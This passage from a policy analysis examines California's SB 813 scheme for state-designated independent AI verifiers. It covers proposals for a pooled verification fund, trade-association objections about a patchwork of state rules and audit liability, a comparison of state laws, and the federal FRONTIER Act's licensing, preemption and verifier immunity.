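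Kalkar and colleagues would stop companies from choosing their verifiers. The law would require companies to pay into a common fund, with fees based on how much work their systems required. An administrator that neither companies nor IVOs helped govern would invite IVOs to bid for each evaluation. It would first reject bids that fell short on expertise or security, and consider cost only when choosing among the rest. A company could object to an IVO over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but it could not pick the replacement. The administrator would pay IVOs for each stage of work they completed, whatever they found, and keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

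In a September 2026 proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh called for a related body, an AI evaluation clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators as well as fund them.

Pooled funding directly addresses the repeat-business problem, since a verifier gains nothing by pleasing a company that cannot rehire it. But the precedents are less close than they look. American public companies pay a mandatory fee to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, but they still hire the auditors themselves. Drug companies' fees support reviews by a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration, rather than by private verifiers. A closer match is Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can appoint an outside expert to review a financial firm at the firm's expense.

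The fund would also move the risk of capture to its administrator, which would control every verifier's income. Kalkar and colleagues propose annual audits and a public body to approve its budget, but acknowledge that many of the institutions in their plan do not exist yet. Some of the authors work for organizations that evaluate AI and might bid for the fund's contracts.

A mandatory fund does not fit a law that makes verification optional. California could try a voluntary version, in which companies that opt in pay the state and accept whichever IVO it assigns. This would stop companies from seeking out a lenient verifier, but fewer might volunteer, especially now that certification no longer protects them from lawsuits.

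## Would state verification schemes add to a patchwork of rules?

TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Business Software Alliance (BSA) worried that with SB 813, an AI company that sells across the country might face a different verification scheme in each state, even if every verifier were strict and independent. The three trade associations objected to different versions of the bill, and some of their objections concern provisions that never became law.

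### What TechNet and the Chamber objected to

TechNet made the patchwork argument against the June 2026 text, under which a state commission would have written an advanced standard for AI systems. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a letter in which TechNet said that states would each define best practice in their own way, and that some definitions might be technically incompatible. Companies would then, TechNet argued, spend more on compliance without making their products safer. TechNet also saw a patchwork forming within California, where two other bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023, proposed separate audits for companion chatbots.

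Both associations wanted established standards bodies to lead. TechNet told the California Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025 that the state should build on the work of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the American National Standards Institute, as its Air Resources Board and Department of Motor Vehicles had done. The Chamber added in 2026 that such bodies bring together thousands of experts on specialized committees over many years. That breadth is their main advantage over a seven-member commission. But Fathom objects to how long they take, because it wants standards that keep up with AI.

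The Chamber also found the 2025 text too vague for companies to tell what the state expected of them. It asked what would count as "significant harm," "heightened care" or an "incident report." Civil society groups had feared that some of the same terms would protect bad verifiers.

In 2026 the Chamber objected that the June text did not say whether the commission had to follow California's Administrative Procedure Act, which lets the public comment on proposed regulations and lets courts review them. It warned that standards that courts and agencies treated as binding might therefore escape those checks. The Assembly committee's staff took up the point and suggested that McNerney apply the act.

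Critics also complained that the 2025 text shut out industry knowledge. TechNet warned that an "overly academic" approach would favor public disclosures and neglect companies' internal testing and risk reduction. Using industry knowledge is hard to reconcile with the fear of capture, because many of the people who know AI systems best work for the companies that verifiers would judge. Later versions gave industry a role in shaping the rules instead. The June text reserved two commission seats for AI businesses, and the enacted law puts engineers from competing companies on the state's working groups.

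### BSA's case against the August text

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, Salesforce and OpenAI, still opposed the bill when it wrote to McNerney on August 25, the day after the last major amendments. It welcomed the removal of the commission and of the state's two tiers of standards, as well as the statement that no company had to hire an IVO or undergo an audit.

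BSA called state designation premature because methods of auditing AI are still developing and vary by system, risk and setting. By approving verifiers now, California might favor certain methods before anyone knew which worked best. BSA also pointed out that the Legislature had not decided which uses of AI need an outside check, and wanted lawmakers to settle that first.

It makes sense to decide whether to require audits before creating a framework for judging auditors, but that order can also delay audits indefinitely. The Chamber and TechNet had signed a letter opposing an earlier auditing bill, partly because no such framework existed. If audits must wait for a framework and the framework must wait for a decision to require audits, California gets neither. BSA did not sign that letter, so it did not contradict itself, but lawmakers heard both arguments from the industry.

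BSA's criticism of the rules for choosing verifiers is stronger. The bill told the Government Operations Agency to consider an applicant's expertise and handling of conflicts of interest, but it did not require minimum experience, a record of similar work, recognized accreditation or independent evidence that the applicant's methods were valid. BSA warned that customers and courts might trust a state designation even if verifiers varied widely in quality. The enacted text still leaves these matters to the agency, which could add such requirements when it writes its criteria.

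BSA also wanted California to rely on international standards. It noted that a joint AI committee of ISO and its sister body for electrical standards has published more than 20 of them. The bill required the agency to align its criteria with existing standards "to the extent practicable," which BSA thought left California too much room to depart from them.

Instead of outside audits, BSA supported requiring companies to run risk management programs and conduct impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI. Companies can adapt both from their existing privacy work. They may well find problems this way, but they would still be judging their own safety, which the backers object to.

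### Could a voluntary audit become a necessity?

BSA objected most specifically to the clause that makes an audit relevant evidence in a lawsuit. It argued that if courts must consider audits, companies will feel pressure to get one defensively. For example, if a chatbot injured a user and the developer had never had an audit, the user's lawyer could ask the jury why the developer skipped a check that the state had created and its competitors had bought.

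BSA asked for a clause to prevent this. It would have barred plaintiffs from establishing negligence, fault or liability solely by showing that the company had no audit, chose not to hire an IVO, or failed to follow a standard identified under the law.

Legislators passed the bill five days later without that clause. The enacted text on GovBuddy only partly meets the request. It creates no liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard," but it does not address what a jury may infer from the lack of an audit.

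The pressure on companies to volunteer is probably modest for now. A missing audit would not prove negligence by itself, and a plaintiff could cite it even without SB 813 if audits became common in the industry. The pressure would grow as more companies volunteered, which Fathom would count as success. TechNet complained in January that the bill offered companies no clear incentive, but BSA complained in August that the incentive might be too strong.

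BSA also objected that nobody could tell which standards the clause covered. The bill referred to standards "identified" under the law without explaining who identifies them or how a court should match one to a particular AI system. The June text was clearer because it required the commission to publish each standard along with the type of system it applied to. The August amendments removed the state's standards, which met one of BSA's objections but created another. The agency could largely solve the problem by publishing a list of the covered standards.

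### How far the state schemes conflict

Sources give two bill numbers for Connecticut's law because legislators passed the pilot program twice. According to Fathom, it passed first in SB 5 and again as Section 47 of HB 5222. Most of this table comes from Kalkar and colleagues' comparison of American schemes as of October 2026, which lists HB 5222 as the enacted law.

| State measure | Who designates verifiers | Is use voluntary? | Risks covered |
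|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (enacted September 2026) | Government Operations Agency | Yes | Risks of AI systems in general |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (enacted May 2026) | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five | Yes | Those in standards set by the state |
| Ohio HB 628 (introduced December 2025) | Attorney General | Yes | Those each verifier chooses to assess |
| Virginia HB 797 (enacted April 2026) | No one; the law orders a study | Not applicable | Not applicable |
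| Illinois SB 315 (enacted July 2026) | No one; auditors must be competent and financially independent | No; annual audits from 2028 | Catastrophic risks |

Only Illinois requires audits, so none of these measures puts a company under two conflicting duties. The Illinois law applies to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Auditors must report whether each company has substantially complied with the law, including whether it has followed its own published safety plans. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, even though OpenAI belongs to the association that opposed California's voluntary scheme.

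The schemes could still duplicate one another. Suppose a company sells hiring software in California, Connecticut and Ohio, and Ohio passes its bill. The company could legally ignore all three schemes. But if it wanted each state's benefit, it might need a verifier with three separate approvals, and Connecticut might test for different risks than the verifier had chosen to assess in Ohio. Verifiers would do much of the extra work, since they would have to apply to each state under different criteria. Large accounting firms could handle this more easily than small specialist evaluators, so a patchwork might leave companies with fewer verifiers to choose from.

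TechNet's warning about incompatible standards is harder to assess because California has not yet written its criteria. The warning would be stronger if the state adopted the mandatory verification that the Government Operations Agency recommended in November, because the largest developers would then have to satisfy both California and Illinois.

### The backers' replies

Freedman disputes that state laws must produce a patchwork. In October 2025 he told Axios that the model could "become national, even if it doesn't come federal." He hoped other states would copy the California bill. Several states could, for example, approve the same verifier, which could then examine a product once and use the result in all of them.

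The idea has spread as Freedman hoped, but the state schemes differ. Connecticut sets the safety goals that verifiers check against, while California does not, and Ohio would let each verifier choose which risks to assess. A single audit would serve several states only if they agreed to accept one another's approvals. A University of Connecticut institute will evaluate Connecticut's pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent and whether to establish such reciprocity. California's law has no equivalent provision.

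California's scheme includes two duties meant to limit the problem, which McNerney accepted as amendments in July. As far as practicable, the agency must align its procedures and criteria with existing audit standards and avoid duplicate requirements. It can, for example, accept a report prepared to meet substantially similar rules elsewhere. These duties help reduce duplication in what California requires, but they cannot make Connecticut or Ohio accept California's approval.

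Sen. Jerry McNerney made a different argument when the state Senate passed the January text. In *CA Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, his office quoted him as saying that if Washington preempted state AI laws, standards would be "the only tool" left to keep AI safe. A voluntary standard imposes no duty on companies, so a federal law that blocks state mandates might not affect it. Bills that appeared in Congress that summer made this a practical question.

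### The Great American AI Act draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Like SB 813, the draft used IVOs, but it would require large frontier developers to hire one for an assessment twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would license the IVOs.

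For three years, the draft would also have displaced state laws on the development of AI models. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it could have overridden several state laws that impose duties on developers, including three on frontier AI. It would not have affected generally applicable laws or rules on how companies use AI after its release, such as those for companion chatbots.

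Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called the draft's preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that a House Democratic commission on AI found the draft inadequate. The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

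### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's frontier AI provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on July 23. Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor, said the bill would set uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork," according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

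Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an under secretary of commerce would license IVOs. A developer would have to retain one if, over the previous three years, it had earned more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The IVO would monitor the developer continuously and report to both the developer and the government at least every six months. Smaller frontier developers that had spent at least $1 billion would need an annual audit, but the auditor would not have to be a licensed IVO.

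Unlike California's law, the bill sets a public goal for IVOs to check against. Developers must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Every IVO would apply the same goal, but two careful IVOs could still disagree widely about the benefits of a new model or the chance that it will help someone build a weapon.

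The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers over transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Unlike the June draft, it sets no end date for the ban. It would probably preempt Illinois's compulsory audits, although lawyers could argue over whether the word "new" exempts existing laws. It would probably also preempt any California law requiring developers to undergo verification for catastrophic risks. SB 813 would probably survive because it imposes no duty on developers, which supports McNerney's view that voluntary standards could outlast preemption.

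For the same reason, the bill would do little to reduce the patchwork that TechNet described. The voluntary schemes in Connecticut and Ohio could continue, and states could still require audits for everyday harms such as discrimination in hiring. The bill would mainly give the largest developers one set of rules for the most extreme risks.

### Immunity for the verifiers

The FRONTIER Act has no safe harbor for developers, but it would protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Kalkar and colleagues note that the June draft gave IVOs similar immunity. The bill's only exception is for death or serious injury caused by an IVO's willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. No one could sue an IVO over property damage from such a catastrophe, or over a death caused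 by the IVO's carelessness.

Some protection may be necessary, since a single billion-dollar claim could ruin a small verifier and few would enter the market without protection. But the immunity gives verifiers one less reason to be thorough, and developers still hire them. The main penalty left for careless work is the loss of a license. The government would have to revoke a verifier's license if a model it had verified failed to meet the bill's goal, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

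### Freedman's response and the bill's prospects

Freedman welcomed the FRONTIER Act. In a statement from Fathom, he said the answer was a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes." Under the bill, verifiers would be accountable mainly to the licensing authority, because an immunity clause would keep most victims from suing them. The statement did not mention that clause or the bill's limits on state law. By praising the bill, Fathom also endorsed compulsory verification for the largest developers, which goes well beyond the voluntary scheme it had sponsored in California.

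Fathom's one priority change was to give the government more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent." The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model only when the danger was present or impending. Before then, a developer would have to explain how it planned to respond to an IVO's recommendations, but the bill leaves it to later regulations to set when corrective action becomes mandatory.

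Kalkar and colleagues criticized the emphasis on catastrophic risk in federal proposals and much state legislation. They argued that it gives priority to AI developers' concerns and neglects more common harms. A hospital or employer needs to know how a system performs in its own setting, and it can learn little about that from an assessment of whether the underlying model could help build a biological weapon. California's law is broad enough to allow assessments of performance in local settings, but the FRONTIER Act does not require them.

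Neither federal proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was referred to House committees on the day it was introduced. In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as introduced and the broader act as a discussion draft. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
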